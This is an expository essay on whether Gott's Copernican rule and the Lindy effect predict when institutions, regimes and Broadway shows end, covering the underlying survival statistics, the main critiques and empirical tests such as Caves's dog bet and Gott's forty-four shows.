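# Do Lindy and Copernican estimates predict when institutions and regimes end?

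## The two rules and how a duration forecast is judged

An age rule forecasts how much longer a thing will last using only how long it has lasted so far. Two such rules are widely known. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott devised the Copernican rule, which gives anything now in existence even odds of doubling its present age. The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularized the Lindy effect, the tendency of some kinds of things to have a longer expected remaining life the older they are. People have applied one or the other to plays, books, firms, governments, states and the human species.

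### Gott at the Berlin Wall

Gott visited the Berlin Wall in the summer of 1969, when it was eight years old. He had no special knowledge of East-West relations, Gott (1997) recalled in *A grim reckoning*, but he knew that his holiday had no connection to the Wall's building or demolition, so he was seeing it at an arbitrary moment in its life. On that basis he told a friend that the Wall had a 50 per cent chance of standing for between 2.67 and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, in November 1989. That success prompted him to write up the method, according to Ferris's New Yorker article *How to Predict Everything* (1999), and the formal version appeared in Nature as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993). The principle, named after the astronomer Copernicus, who moved the Earth out of the centre of the universe, is that an observer's position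 in time, as in space, is unlikely to be special.

Let T be a thing's total lifespan and t its age when observed. If the moment of observation is not special, t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and T, so there is a one-half chance that it falls between T/4 and 3T/4. The remaining life is 3t when t is T/4 and t/3 when t is 3T/4, so there is also a one-half chance that the remaining life is between t/3 and 3t. For the Berlin Wall, observed when it was 8 years old, that range is 2.67 to 24 years.

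Scientists usually ask for 95 per cent confidence, so Gott excluded the first and last 2.5 per cent, or 1/40, of the total lifetime. The remaining life then lies between 1/39 of the age, if 39/40 of the lifetime has passed, and 39 times the age, if only 1/40 has passed.

Caves (2000) also sets out a one-sided form in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. An observer who arrives at a random moment has a 1/(1+Y) chance of arriving within the first 1/(1+Y) of a thing's whole life, in which case its future is at least Y times as long as its past. The chance is a half when Y is 1, a quarter when Y is 3, and a tenth when Y is 9. Caves does not accept the step from "a random moment" to a forecast for a thing of known age, because he thinks this step requires some prior opinion about how long such things last.

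Gott set limits on the rule. He would not use it at a friend's wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests come to see it begin and so observe it at a special moment. He thought the rule most useful where nobody has records of similar things, as with the human race, and conceded that statistics on people who have died predict a person's lifespan better.

The Wall's fall proves rather little about the method. A forecast with even odds comes true half the time, and Gott published the method only after this one had come true. The rule's median estimate was also eight more years, but the Wall stood for another 20.

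### From comedians to books

The Lindy effect goes back to "Lindy's Law", a 1964 article in The New Republic by the writer Albert Goldman. The title refers to Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met to discuss show-business news. The regulars held that a television comedian's career depended on his total exposure. A comedian who took on a weekly programme would probably not last beyond a season, while one who kept to specials and guest appearances might go on into old age. They seem to have thought that a comedian has a fixed stock of material and uses it up, which would make heavy past exposure a bad sign for the future.

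The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot used the name in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982) for nearly the opposite claim. He wrote that however long a person's past collected works, they will on average continue for an equal additional amount. Mandelbrot counted works rather than years, but later versions kept the proportion. In *The Lindy Effect*, a careful formal treatment, Ord (2023) doubts that Goldman or the delicatessen's regulars were describing Mandelbrot's principle.

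Taleb gave the idea its present form in *Antifragile* (2012). A book that has been in print for forty years can expect another forty, and if it survives ten more it can then expect another fifty. He confined the claim to what he called the nonperishable, meaning things without a natural upper bound on their lifespan, such as books and technologies. Human beings and other perishable things lose expected life with every day that passes. (Taleb also wrote that each year survived "doubles the additional life expectancy", which does not fit his own example, where ten more years in print add ten years to the expectation.)

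The name "Lindy" covers two different claims. In the broad version, expected remaining life grows with age, by any amount. In the narrow version, it is proportional to age, and usually equal to it. Taleb's stated position, given in a footnote, is the broad version, with equality as a special case. *Lindy's Law* (Eliazar, 2017) calls the broad tendency "anti-aging."

The narrow version splits again, according to whether the mean or the median remaining life equals the age. Both versions require lifetimes to follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of things still in existence falls as a power of age. If the mean remaining life always equals the age, the share surviving is inversely proportional to the square of age. Half of the firms that reach twenty are then gone within about eight years and only a quarter reach forty, but a few very long-lived ones pull the mean remaining life up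 to twenty years. If the median equals the age instead, half of the firms that reach twenty also reach forty, a third reach sixty and a quarter reach eighty. This is Gott's 1/(1+Y), so the Copernican rule and the median version of the narrow Lindy effect give the same forecast, though they are derived differently. The mean remaining life in the median version is infinite, and as Ord points out, the two narrow versions cannot both be true of the same class of things.

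An intermediate possibility is that median remaining life rises in a straight line with age but starts above zero for something brand new. *The Median Residual Lifetime*, a paper in *Operations Research* that uses the length of strikes as its example, proves that only one family of distributions, a close relative of the ordinary Pareto, behaves this way.

### Survival, hazard and the life table

We can check whether any of this holds for a given class of things by counting. In each of three imaginary classes of newspaper, 240 titles have reached the age of ten, and someone records how many are still printing at later ages.

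| Titles still printing at age | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling hazard | 240 | 120 | 80 | 60 | 48 |
| Constant hazard | 240 | 120 | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| Rising hazard | 240 | 216 | 144 | 48 | 0 |

Each row is a life table, a record of how many members of a class survived to each age. Dividing a row by 240 gives the survival function, the share still in existence at each age. The hazard is the instantaneous rate at which things that have reached a given age end, and the share of survivors lost over the following decade is a rough measure of it. In the top row that share falls from a half to a third, a quarter and a fifth. In the middle row it is always a half. In the bottom row it rises from a tenth to a third, two thirds and then all.

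The median remaining life at some age is the number of years along the row until the number alive at that age has halved. In the top row, a title aged ten has ten more years and a title aged twenty has twenty more, which is the median version of the narrow Lindy effect. In the middle row, the median is ten years at every age. Such a class is memoryless, meaning that its lifetimes are exponentially distributed and a title's age doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. Taleb gives the example of crocodiles in the wild, whose life expectancy is short and stays the same at every age. *Some (mis)Understanding of life Expectancy, with some good news* (2021), a post on his Fooled by Randomness website, mentions a controversy over whether this is also true of very old people, with perhaps two years left at both 100 and 120. In the bottom row, which is the most like ordinary human ageing,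 a title aged ten has about 22 more years and a title aged thirty has between seven and eight.

The Copernican rule's central estimate is right for every title in the top row. In the middle row it is right at age ten but three times too long at age thirty. In the bottom row it is less than half the true median for the ten-year-old title and four times too long for the thirty-year-old. One should expect an age rule to give estimates that are too short for young titles and too long for old ones wherever the hazard does not fall with age.

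### Coverage and sharpness

An interval forecast can fail on coverage or on sharpness. Coverage is the share of cases whose true end falls inside the interval, which should be half for a 50 per cent interval. Sharpness is how narrow the interval is. In the middle row of the table, Gott's 50 per cent interval for a newspaper aged thirty runs from 10 to 90 more years. Half of the thirty-year-old titles close within ten years and almost none last another ninety, so the interval covers very nearly 50 per cent of them. According to the life table, a quarter of the titles close within about four years and three quarters within twenty, so an interval from 4 to 20 years has the same coverage and is a fifth as wide.

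The agreement at thirty is also partly an accident. In the same row the Copernican interval covers 67 per cent of titles aged ten and only 31 per cent of those aged fifty. Errors at different ages tend to cancel when added up. Ord shows that if every person's remaining life is estimated once in each year of that life, always as equal to their present age, exactly half of the estimates will be too high and half too low, whatever the survival function. Where the Lindy effect is absent, the estimates will still usually be very wrong. The estimate with the smallest average error is the true median remaining life, calculated from the survival function. It equals the person's age only under the Pareto distribution in which the number of survivors halves with each doubling of age.

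Gott's tests on New York shows and on world leaders checked coverage, meaning how often the outcome fell within the predicted interval, and wide intervals pass such checks easily. He took everything that was running or in office on one day, which makes a length-biased sample, because a show that runs for ten years is far more likely to be open on a given date than one that runs for a month. An overall success rate can also hide differences within a population. Gott (2007) calculated in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that the 95 per cent interval will prove right for 96 per cent of the people alive when the Nature paper came out. Yet the success rate is highest among the middle-aged and lower among the very young and the very old. The rule gives a one-year-old at most 39 more years, which most babies outlive, and a ninety-year-old at least 2.3 more years, which some do not live.

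The 95 per cent interval can be so wide that, even when the forecast is right, it is hard to think of a decision it could help with. In *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, a New York Times essay, Glanz (2000) describes asking Gott in 1996 when the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917, would win again. Gott's answer was that it would take more than two years but happen before the year 5077. They won in 2005. For the Soviet Union, which Gott had visited in 1977, the rule gave between 17 months and 2,145 years. The state fell 14 years after his visit, which was also within the interval.

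Gott best illustrates the gap between coverage and sharpness with three forecasts for Bill Clinton, who on 27 May 1993 had been president for 127 days. The Copernican rule gave a range of 3 to 4,953 more days. An informed forecast, which uses more than age, can start from the tenures of earlier presidents, 40 of whom had served longer than 127 days. If Clinton was not special among them, there was about a 95 per cent chance that his tenure would fall between the shortest of those 40, Garfield's, and the longest, Franklin Roosevelt's, which gave a range of 72 to 4,295 more days. Gott then took into account the fixed date on which a term ends, the two-term limit, and the chances of death, resignation, impeachment and re-election, and got 226 to 2,796 more days. Clinton left office 2,795 days after 27 May 1993, within all three ranges.

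All three intervals contain the true date, but the upper end of the Copernican interval is about 1,500 times its lower end, compared with about 60 times for the life table and 12 times for the forecast that included the constitutional rules. Gott compared this to two telescopes, where a sharper one that narrows down the position of a source does not show that the blurrier one was mistaken. This is a fair argument that the Copernican interval isn't wrong just because it is wide, but it leaves open whether the rule is worth using when a more precise forecast is available.

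### What counts as an end

All of these calculations assume that a thing has a definite start date and end date. Newspapers come close to meeting this assumption, and presidents come closer, but institutions often do not.

Mergers are the most common difficulty in deciding how long an institution lasted. Suppose that a bank founded in 1920 changes its name in 1980 and merges with a larger rival in 2000. One compiler will record a single institution that lasted eighty years. Another will count the renamed bank as a new institution and record two, lasting sixty and twenty years. A third may say that the bank still exists as part of its successor. The choice affects the forecast. In 1999, the Copernican rule gives a median end date of 2078 for an institution founded in 1920 and 2018 for one founded in 1980. The choice also affects the life table, because a compiler who counts every renaming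 as an end will record many short-lived institutions and very few old ones.

Gott's own examples depend on how the start and end are defined. He generally counts a thing as ended when it ceases to exist or when nobody is left to observe it, whichever happens first. For human spaceflight, he counted the total number of future years in which people fly, excluding any idle periods. The 1997 British general election shows how much the starting date can matter. In 1993, three mathematicians applied Gott's formula to the Conservative government, then 14 years old, which puts the median end in 2007. Gott applied it to the Conservative prime minister, John Major, who had been in office for 938 days, which puts the median end in late 1995. Both tenures ended with the election in May 1997.

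Gradual decline is harder to date, since there may be no event that marks the end. An empire can lose its provinces one at a time over two centuries while its court still issues decrees. A treaty may remain legally in force long after its parties have stopped observing it. Historians settle on a conventional date, often one that makes a good ending. Even the end of the Berlin Wall is somewhat hard to date, because the border opened in November 1989 and most of the concrete came down the following year.

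A disagreement of a few decades about when an institution or regime ended can change whether a median or a 50 per cent interval counts as correct, though it will seldom matter for an interval that runs from 1/39 to 39 times the age. A forecaster therefore has to define the end before making the forecast, since someone who picks the date afterwards can nearly always find one that fits.

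## When age carries information about remaining life

Even when everyone agrees on the dates, Gott's rule assumes that observing a thing of known age at a random moment lets you forecast how much longer it will last. The physicist Carlton Caves objected in 2000 that an observer who knows the age has to ask how long things of that kind last after reaching it, and that the randomness of the moment has no bearing on the answer.

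### What a random moment settles

In a simpler 2008 restatement, Caves plots every current member of a class on a graph, with age on the horizontal axis and remaining life on the vertical. Members that will last forty years in total lie on one diagonal, which runs from age zero with forty years left to age forty with none left. If the moment of observation is random, members lie evenly along each diagonal. Half of those on any diagonal therefore have more life ahead than behind, and a share of 1/(1+Y) have at least Y times as much ahead as behind. Because this holds for every diagonal, it holds for the whole class, whatever its mix of short and long lives.

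An observer who learns that a thing is thirty years old is dealing only with the thirty-year-olds, which lie on a vertical line on the graph. Some will end at thirty-one and others perhaps at three hundred, in proportions that differ from class to class. If S(t) is the survival function, the chance that a thing of age t lasts at least Y times its present age again is

S((1+Y)t) / S(t).

The ratio S((1+Y)t)/S(t) is the share of institutions reaching age t that also reach (1+Y)t. In the memoryless class of newspapers described earlier, 120 titles reach the age of twenty and 30 reach forty, so a twenty-year-old title has a one in four chance of doubling its age, whereas the Copernican rule gives it one in two. The ratio equals 1/(1+Y) at every age only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t, which means that the share of lifespans close to T is proportional to 1/T². This is the Pareto distribution in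 which the number of survivors halves with each doubling of age.

In one of Caves's examples, a captive knows that a timer will release poison gas thirty minutes after someone sets it. If he wakes to hear it ticking and cannot see the dial, he can reasonably think he is equally likely to be at any point in the thirty minutes. If the dial shows that twenty minutes have passed, he has ten left. The Copernican rule would still give him a two-thirds chance of ten minutes or more, and a one-third chance of forty or more.

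### The dispute over the Bayesian derivation

Gott had a second justification for the rule, based on Bayes's theorem, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. It came out of an exchange in Nature in 1994, a year after his original paper. A critic, P. Buch, wrote that such a forecast requires a prior distribution, an opinion about how long the thing will last in total, formed before learning its age. Buch showed that the Copernican rule follows from a prior proportional to 1/T, where T is the total lifespan. This prior gives every order of magnitude the same probability, so a lifespan between one and ten years is as likely as one between ten and a hundred. If the observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in the thing's life, the probability of finding it at a particular age is also proportional to 1/T. Multiplying the two gives a probability proportional to 1/T²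 for all lifespans longer than the present age, and the rule follows.

Buch thought this counted against Gott, because probabilities proportional to 1/T do not add up to one. Gott replied that the distribution does add up to one after the observer has learned the age, and he adopted the derivation as his own. Caves agrees with Gott on this point but objects that the derivation leaves out a factor from length-biased sampling.

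Suppose that every year a town gains one club that will last a single year and one that will last nine. Half of all clubs founded are short-lived, but on any given date one short-lived club and nine long-lived ones are open. The chance of finding a thing in progress is proportional to how long it lasts, so the lifespans of things in progress follow the original distribution weighted by lifespan. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, calculated this effect for signals from alien technology, assuming a minimum lifespan of one year, a steady rate of new signals and the version of the Lindy effect in which mean remaining life is proportional to age. In one case, 95 per cent of all signals last less than about 4.5 years, but 95 per cent of detected signals last less than 20 years. Social scientists knew of such problems long before Gott. John Q (2007), in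 the blog post *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans*, points to his colleagues in labour economics, who were working out how to infer the length of spells of unemployment.

Gott's derivation assumes that the observer has found the thing in progress. According to Caves, the prior must therefore be multiplied by the total lifespan T, which cancels the 1/T chance of finding the thing at a particular age. The observer keeps the original prior over lifespans, except that those shorter than the present age are ruled out. This gives the Copernican rule only if the original prior is proportional to 1/T². Caves grants that this prior is special, because it is the only one that leaves the forecast unchanged when past and future are multiplied by the same factor. For a thing with no identifiable time scale, he calls Gott's rule the "best bet".

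The philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland defend Gott's version in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006). Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, had called the argument self-refuting, but in 2005 Monton added a note saying he now thought it mostly right. The 2006 paper imagines a visitor to a park on another planet who knows nothing about geysers. A sign by one geyser says it has been spouting for ten minutes, and a sign by another says ten years. Nearly everyone would expect the second to go on longer. Monton and Kierland add that the visitor has no reason to prefer minutes to years as a unit, and the physicist E. T. Jaynes had proved that someone with no preferred unit and no preferred date must use the 1/T prior. The rule is also consistent over time, because a visitor who applies it at ten minutes, waits another ten and updates by Bayes's theorem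 gets the same forecast as one who first applies it at twenty.

They reply to the objection about the missing factor of T that Gott's prior can describe the geysers spouting now rather than all geysers that will ever exist, in which case it already allows for length bias. This is a good reply, and Caves's 2008 paper also treats a prior of 1/T² for everything that ever exists as equivalent to a prior of 1/T for what exists now. The two sides agree about the mathematics but disagree about how often anyone is as ignorant as the visitor to the park.

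### A memoryless class on a random date

A case with an exact answer shows most clearly how an estimate can be right about a class without being right about each member. Suppose that associations of some kind have exponentially distributed lifetimes with a mean, τ, of twenty years, that people found them at a steady rate, and that a researcher lists all those in existence on one date. Because the hazard is constant, each association has a mean remaining life of twenty years, whatever its age. The ages on the list follow the same exponential distribution, because the number of associations now aged t is proportional to the share that survives to t. Because of length bias, the total lives of the listed associations will average forty years, twice the average for all associations ever founded.

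Age and remaining life are therefore two independent draws from the same distribution. The chance that remaining life is at least Y times age is 1/(1+Y), as Gott's rule requires, so his 95 per cent interval contains the true end for exactly 95 per cent of the associations on the list. For an association of known age, the chance depends on that age and is generally not 95 per cent.

| Present age | True chance of doubling that age | Coverage of the 50% interval | Coverage of the 95% interval |
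|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 years (0.01τ) | 99% | 3% | 32% |
| 2 years (0.1τ) | 90% | 23% | 98% |
| 20 years (τ) | 37% | 67% | 97% |
| 60 years (3τ) | 5% | 37% | 93% |

The Copernican rule gives every association in the table an even chance of doubling its age, which is right only for those about fourteen years old. At other ages, the rule's 95 per cent interval is so wide that it obscures most of the error. At sixty, for example, it runs from a year and a half to 2,340 more years. A fixed interval of half a year to 74 more years also has 95 per cent coverage, and has it at every age.

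If the researcher predicts that each association on the list will last as long again as it already has, the average error will be τ, or twenty years. If the researcher instead predicts the true median remaining life of 0.69τ, just under fourteen years, for all of them, the average error will also be 0.69τ. Using age increases the average error by almost half because, in a memoryless class, age only adds noise to the forecast.

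In his letter to Nature, Buch pointed out that the rule contradicts the properties of exponential decay. Gott conceded that it does not apply when the decay rate is known, but said that it applies when the rate is unknown.

### Why the estimate is right half the time

Ord proves without probability theory that the Lindy estimate, which sets remaining life equal to present age, is too high as often as it is too low. If someone lives to eighty and we make the estimate once in every year of that life, the estimate at thirty is thirty more years, which is too low, and the estimate at sixty is sixty more, which is too high. Every estimate in the first forty years is too low, and every estimate in the last forty is too high. A life of any length splits in half the same way. If we draw each life in a population as a horizontal bar, in effect laying Caves's diagonals flat, the estimates that are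 too low fill the left half of every bar and so make up half of the total.

The balance between past and remaining life depends on observing whole lives. A snapshot on one date needs two further assumptions, which Caves spells out in his account of the Copernican premise. Things must be equally likely to start at any time, and the distribution of their lifespans must not change with their start date. Caves gives the example of twentieth-century Britain, where life expectancy rose, so a person met at random probably had more life ahead than behind. The balance also fails for a class in which foundings are becoming more frequent, because a snapshot then includes more things in the first half of their lives than in the second.

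### Twenty-four dogs

Caves wanted to find out whether Gott believed his own probabilities, so he looked for a bet that could be settled within a reasonable time. On 21 October and 2 December 1999, he wrote to everyone in his department at the University of New Mexico, including staff and graduate students, to ask about their pet dogs. He put a notarized list of 24 dogs, with their names, dates of birth, breeds and caretakers, in his personnel file.

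The Copernican rule gives each dog an even chance of living to twice its age. For each of the six dogs more than ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott that the dog would not reach twice the age it had on 3 December 1999. Gott would win $2,000 if it did and lose $1,000 if it did not. By his own rule, Gott could expect to make $500 on each dog, or $3,000 in all. (The 2000 paper gave the total as $6,000, and the 2008 paper corrected it.) He would lose money overall only if at least five of the six dogs died before reaching twice their age, which by the rule had a probability of 7/64, or about 11 per cent.

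Gott turned the bet down. "I don't do bets," he said, according to Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000), and he considered this one biased against his theory. He maintained that his rule held for a dog picked at random from the list, and he expected the 95 per cent formula to have worked for about 95 per cent of the 24 dogs once all had died. He told Glanz that Caves had chosen the sample unfairly. Caves took the refusal as an admission that Gott did not believe the rule for dogs.

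In May and June 2008 Caves contacted the caretakers. All six dogs had died before reaching twice the age they were when he offered the bets, so he would have won $6,000.

Gott was probably right about the 24 dogs. But nobody can use the rule to forecast how long something will last without knowing its age, and knowing its age amounts to selecting it by age, which is all Caves did with his six dogs. On Caves's graph, Gott made his predictions about the vertical lines but would stand by them only for the graph as a whole. The bet does not show that the rule fails for things people know less about than dogs. Monton and Kierland object that Caves portrays Gott as claiming a universal law, although Gott had set limits on the rule. But Gott did not always keep to those limits. He applied the formula to himself at age 46, which gave him between 1.2 and 1,806 more years, and told his readers they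 could use it to forecast how long their current relationship would last.

### Is a random moment an assumption or a finding?

The philosopher Elliott Sober goes further than Caves in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* (2003). He argues that treating the present as a random draw from a thing's lifetime is an empirical claim, with consequences we can check. He compares Gott's checks on the 95 per cent interval to testing whether a coin is fair by seeing if a hundred tosses give between 1 and 99 heads. The assumption also implies that, of repressive regimes that have lasted fifty years, one in forty will end within the next 1.3 years and one in forty will last more than 1,950 years longer. Sober bets that far fewer than one in forty will last that long. He has not counted regimes, so this is a guess, though few people would probably dispute it.

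Sober also cites evidence from fossils. The biologist Leigh Van Valen found in 1973 that, within various groups of organisms, the probability that a genus or family dies out does not depend on how long it has existed. Some researchers have also reported such a constant hazard for companies and empires. Sober admits that Van Valen's finding concerns genera and families, whereas Gott's forecast was about a species. Gott held that there are no records of anything like the human race. Sober replies that if we have no data, "you should go out and get some," and asks why the lifespans of other species should not count, or, for the Berlin Wall, those of other barriers that governments have built to divide a population.

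Monton and Kierland reply that this doesn't help someone who has to make a forecast before the data come in. A person who truly had no expectations would be no more surprised to see a geyser stop after millions of years than after a few seconds, and they think such agnosticism is hard to maintain. However, they end up defending something much weaker than Gott's rule. They call any revision that gives older things longer futures a "Gott-like shift". If we meet two couples, one married for a few weeks and the other for many years, it's reasonable to expect the second marriage to outlast the first, but not to use Gott's numbers, since we know a good deal about marriages. There are also "anti-Gott-like shifts", which give older things shorter futures, as with adult human beings. Which shift applies depends on the prior. They add that almost any realistic prior has an upper limit. Nobody thinks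 a marriage could last several centuries, for example, so Gott's rule goes wrong for the oldest members of a class even where it works for the rest.

Monton and Kierland have a further answer to Caves, for cases where the two factors don't cancel. Suppose a visitor knows that all geysers spout either for an hour or for many years, but not which. If a guide takes her to see one begin, she learns nothing about which it is, because she would have seen its first few minutes in either case. If she instead comes across a geyser that has been spouting for a few minutes, Monton and Kierland take this as evidence for the hour. Caves would say that finding a geyser in progress is evidence for the long duration, and that the two pieces of evidence cancel exactly. They do cancel if geysers start at a steady rate, but not if the visitor knows that every geyser in the park is currently spouting. In that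 case, age is informative again. Monton and Kierland call this example somewhat far-fetched.

By 2008 Caves thought that people citing his critique had not understood it. He listed five papers, including those by Sober and by Monton and Kierland, and *Lifetime prediction from only present age: Fact or fiction?* by the statisticians Ledford, Marriott and Crowder (2001).

### Where a Lindy effect comes from

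If only the distribution of lifetimes matters, the question for any class is what could produce a distribution in which older things have longer expected remaining lives. Ord collects several mechanisms, which have very different implications for forecasters.

Age carries information about remaining life most directly when the hazard itself falls with age. A Pareto distribution has a hazard of α/t, where t is the age and α is a constant, so the hazard halves whenever the age doubles. Since the narrow Lindy effect requires a Pareto distribution, the proportion between remaining life and age fixes α. Ord reports that Eliazar showed that α is 1 + 1/p if the mean remaining life is always p times the age. If the median is always q times the age, α is ln 2/ln(1+q), so α is 1 under Gott's rule. An institution could have a falling hazard because it learns from the crises it survives. Taleb calls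 things that gain strength from stress in this way antifragile.

A Lindy effect can also come purely from not knowing the size of a constant hazard. Pierre-Simon Laplace considered an urn with an unknown proportion of black and white balls. Someone draws n balls, replacing each one, and all of them are white. If every proportion was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n+2). Forecasters still use a version of this result, Laplace's rule of succession, as a baseline. The chance that at least the next m balls are also white is (n+1)/(n+m+1), which is a half when m is n+1. A run of white balls therefore has about an even chance of at least doubling in length, even though the urn never changes.

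Ord extends this to continuous time by assuming a constant hazard that is equally likely to take any value between zero and a maximum K. Averaging over the possible exponential curves gives a survival function of (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt), which soon becomes indistinguishable from 1/(Kt). With a maximum hazard of one half per year, a one-year-old thing has about an 80 per cent chance of reaching two, and a twenty-year-old thing has a 50 per cent chance of reaching forty, as the Copernican rule predicts. Age is informative here because each year of survival is evidence against the higher hazards. Ord writes, "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." Even if the object is deteriorating, with a hazard that rises in proportion to age at an unknown rate, its mean remaining life still ends up roughly equal to its age. The effect disappears only when the hazard rises exponentially,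 as it does in human old age.

The Lindy effect lasts only if the hazard, the risk of ending in a given year, can fall arbitrarily close to zero. If every institution of some kind has at least a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, from war or changes of fashion, the median remaining life can never exceed 69 years, however old the institution is. The Lindy effect will hold among young institutions of that kind but fade as they age.

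The same mathematics applies to a population that mixes sturdy and fragile members. Suppose a thousand societies are founded on the same day. Each has a constant hazard, but half are fragile, with a median life of five years, and half are sturdy, with a median life of fifty. At the start, the median remaining life of the whole group is 13 years. After twenty years, about 31 fragile and 379 sturdy societies are left, and the median remaining life is 44 years. No society has become stronger. The median has risen because the early losses removed most of the fragile ones, and it can never exceed fifty. *The Median Residual Lifetime* singles out one family of distributions, in which the median remaining life rises in a straight line with age. This family is also a mixture, and it arises when each strike has a constant hazard and the hazards vary from strike to strike according to a gamma distribution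 (a flexible bell-like or sloping curve for positive numbers).

Whether a class is a mixture matters to a forecaster because, in the example, someone who can tell a sturdy society from a fragile one doesn't need to know its age. Ord points out that a Lindy effect in a whole class need not hold for each type within it, contrary to Taleb's view that it applies at every level of detail, to each type of car as well as to cars in general. Radioactive isotopes taken together show a Lindy effect because those with short half-lives disappear first, but no single isotope shows one. A life table alone can't show whether the members of a class are growing stronger or the weak ones are dropping out. Finding out would require inspecting the members individually or repeating an experiment on a single one.

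Ord attributes another mechanism to Taleb, in which a thing's health drifts up and down at random, with no tendency in either direction, and the thing ends when its health hits a floor. A company that lives off its cash reserves might behave like this. If all members start at the same level, those that survive for a long time have mostly drifted well above the floor. Lifetimes then follow a power law with an α of one half, for which the median remaining life is three times the age, so the Copernican rule would greatly underestimate it.

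The uncertainty in Laplace's urn is the forecaster's, while the mixture of societies would show up in a count. Ord therefore distinguishes an epistemic Lindy effect, found in someone's rational estimates, from an empirical one, found in the records. Data can refute only the empirical kind. Someone who knows the distribution of lifetimes will find either both or neither. Gott's 1/T prior is the purest case of the epistemic kind. Ord notes that it depends on knowing nothing at all, because any further information about the class will generally break the power law.

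### Time scales in human institutions

Caves thinks we do know something about how long most human institutions last, because the people who run them and people's loyalty to them both change over a generation of thirty years or over a lifetime. To show what difference this makes, he compared three hazards, or yearly chances of ending, for the journal Nature, which was 123 years old in 1993. The Copernican rule amounts to a hazard of one divided by the age. The second hazard was a constant one in sixty per year, sixty years being roughly the human time scale, and the third was an intermediate hazard that falls with the square root of age.

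| Assumed hazard | Hazard in 1993 | Chance of 123 more years | Chance of 492 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copernican rule | 0.8% a year | 50% | 20% |
| Falls with the square root of age | 1.2% a year | 31% | 3% |
| Constant | 1.7% a year | 13% | 0.03% |

The three hazards are similar in 1993, and no one could tell them apart by watching a single journal for a few years. Over five centuries, though, they lead to forecasts that differ by a factor of several hundred. The sixty years are Caves's guess, and he says the exact values don't matter, so the table is not evidence that Nature will close sooner than Gott thought. Finding out which row is closest to the truth would require a life table of scientific journals. Even then, Caves would expect to learn more about an established periodical from its balance sheet and subscription trend than from its age.

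## Broadway runs

Several researchers have counted the lifetimes of Broadway shows, unlike those of scientific journals. Each show has a known opening night, last performance and number of performances, so there is little dispute about when it ended. Gott also used New York stage shows for the best-known test of his rule.

### Forty-four shows

On 27 May 1993, the day Nature published his paper, Gott looked up every play and musical listed in The New Yorker, on and off Broadway, and phoned the theatres to ask when each had opened. He gave each of the 44 shows then running a 95 per cent interval for when it would close, based only on its age. Gott reported in 1997 that 36 had closed, all within their intervals, and Ferris gave the same count in 1999. The count was 37 in Gott's 2001 book, according to Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?*. By 2016 it was 42, according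 to a news article that a commenter copied into MetaFilter's *Please remember to return your library books before then* (2017).

That article does not name the two shows still open. One was almost certainly The Phantom of the Opera, which opened in January 1988. The other was probably either Perfect Crime, an off-Broadway thriller running since 1987, or Blue Man Group, which opened in 1991. Phantom closed in April 2023, nearly thirty years after Gott's forecast, and Blue Man Group ended its New York run in February 2025. Gott remarked that he could be wrong about both survivors and still have 95 per cent right, but neither forecast could have failed by then, because none of the three shows could outlast its interval before the 2050s.

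Gott's published examples show how wide his intervals were. Farnam Street's *copernican principle* reprints some of them in a passage from Ferris's article. The table adds Phantom and the closing date of Cats.

| Show | Days open on 27 May 1993 | 95% interval for the further run | Actual further run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marisol | 7 | 4 hours to 39 weeks | 10 days |
| Kiss of the Spider Woman | 24 | 15 hours to 2.6 years | 765 days |
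| The Will Rogers Follies | 757 | 19 days to 81 years | 101 days |
| The Phantom of the Opera | 1,948 | 50 days to 208 years | 10,916 days |
| Cats | 3,885 | 100 days to 414 years | 2,663 days |

The rule predicted that a show one month old would run for anywhere from less than a day to about 3.2 years more. Of the shows in the table, Kiss of the Spider Woman came closest to exceeding its upper limit, and would have done so had it run another six months. The rule's median estimate was far too short for Kiss of the Spider Woman, at 24 more days, and far too long for The Will Rogers Follies, at 757. Gott's 50 per cent interval would have been right only for Marisol and Cats. But five shows that happen to have been written about are not a fair sample, and a proper check of the 50 per cent interval would need the dates for all 44.

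### Why almost any theatre district would pass

Any class observed on one date should pass Gott's test if its members begin at a steady rate, as the previous section explained. If every show in a city ran for exactly one year, Gott's interval would be right about 95 per cent of the time, failing only for shows in the first or last nine days of their run. But anyone who knew that shows ran for a year could predict every closing date, while Gott's interval for a show with one month left would extend another 36 years.

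Gott's result is therefore very weak evidence about how age relates to remaining life on Broadway, and it is not a strong test of the 95 per cent figure either. Among 44 shows, one would expect about two misses, and the chance of none is about one in ten.

The date was also less arbitrary than it looks. Nominations for the Tony Awards, Broadway's main prizes, come out in early May, and the ceremony is in early June. About a third of all Broadway shows open between March and early May, according to NYU Stern's *Broadway show survival*, a summary of research at New York University's business school. About 95 per cent of the open-ended ones are still running when the nominations come out, because producers wait to see whether they will benefit. In late May, therefore, an unusual number of young shows are running, and many producers will decide within weeks whether to close. This breaks the assumption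 that shows open at a steady rate, but it hardly affects an interval this wide.

Caves extended his objection about things of known age to the New York plays. Whether Gott's forecasts for individual shows were any good depends on how a show's risk of closing changes with age.

### Does a long run make closing less likely?

In a 2004 paper on the survival of Broadway productions, the economist David Maddison found that a show's risk of closing declines as its run gets longer. If the risk declines throughout the run, the broad version of the Lindy effect holds on Broadway.

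The narrow version did less well. Maddison ranked the shows from longest-running to shortest and compared the logarithm of each show's rank with its number of performances. A show's rank is the number of shows that lasted at least as long, so this traces the survival function. If runs followed a Pareto distribution, the logarithms of rank and run length would lie on a straight line. Maddison found a significant departure from this pattern, so remaining life on Broadway cannot be proportional to age throughout, whatever the multiple, and the Copernican rule can't be right for shows of every age.

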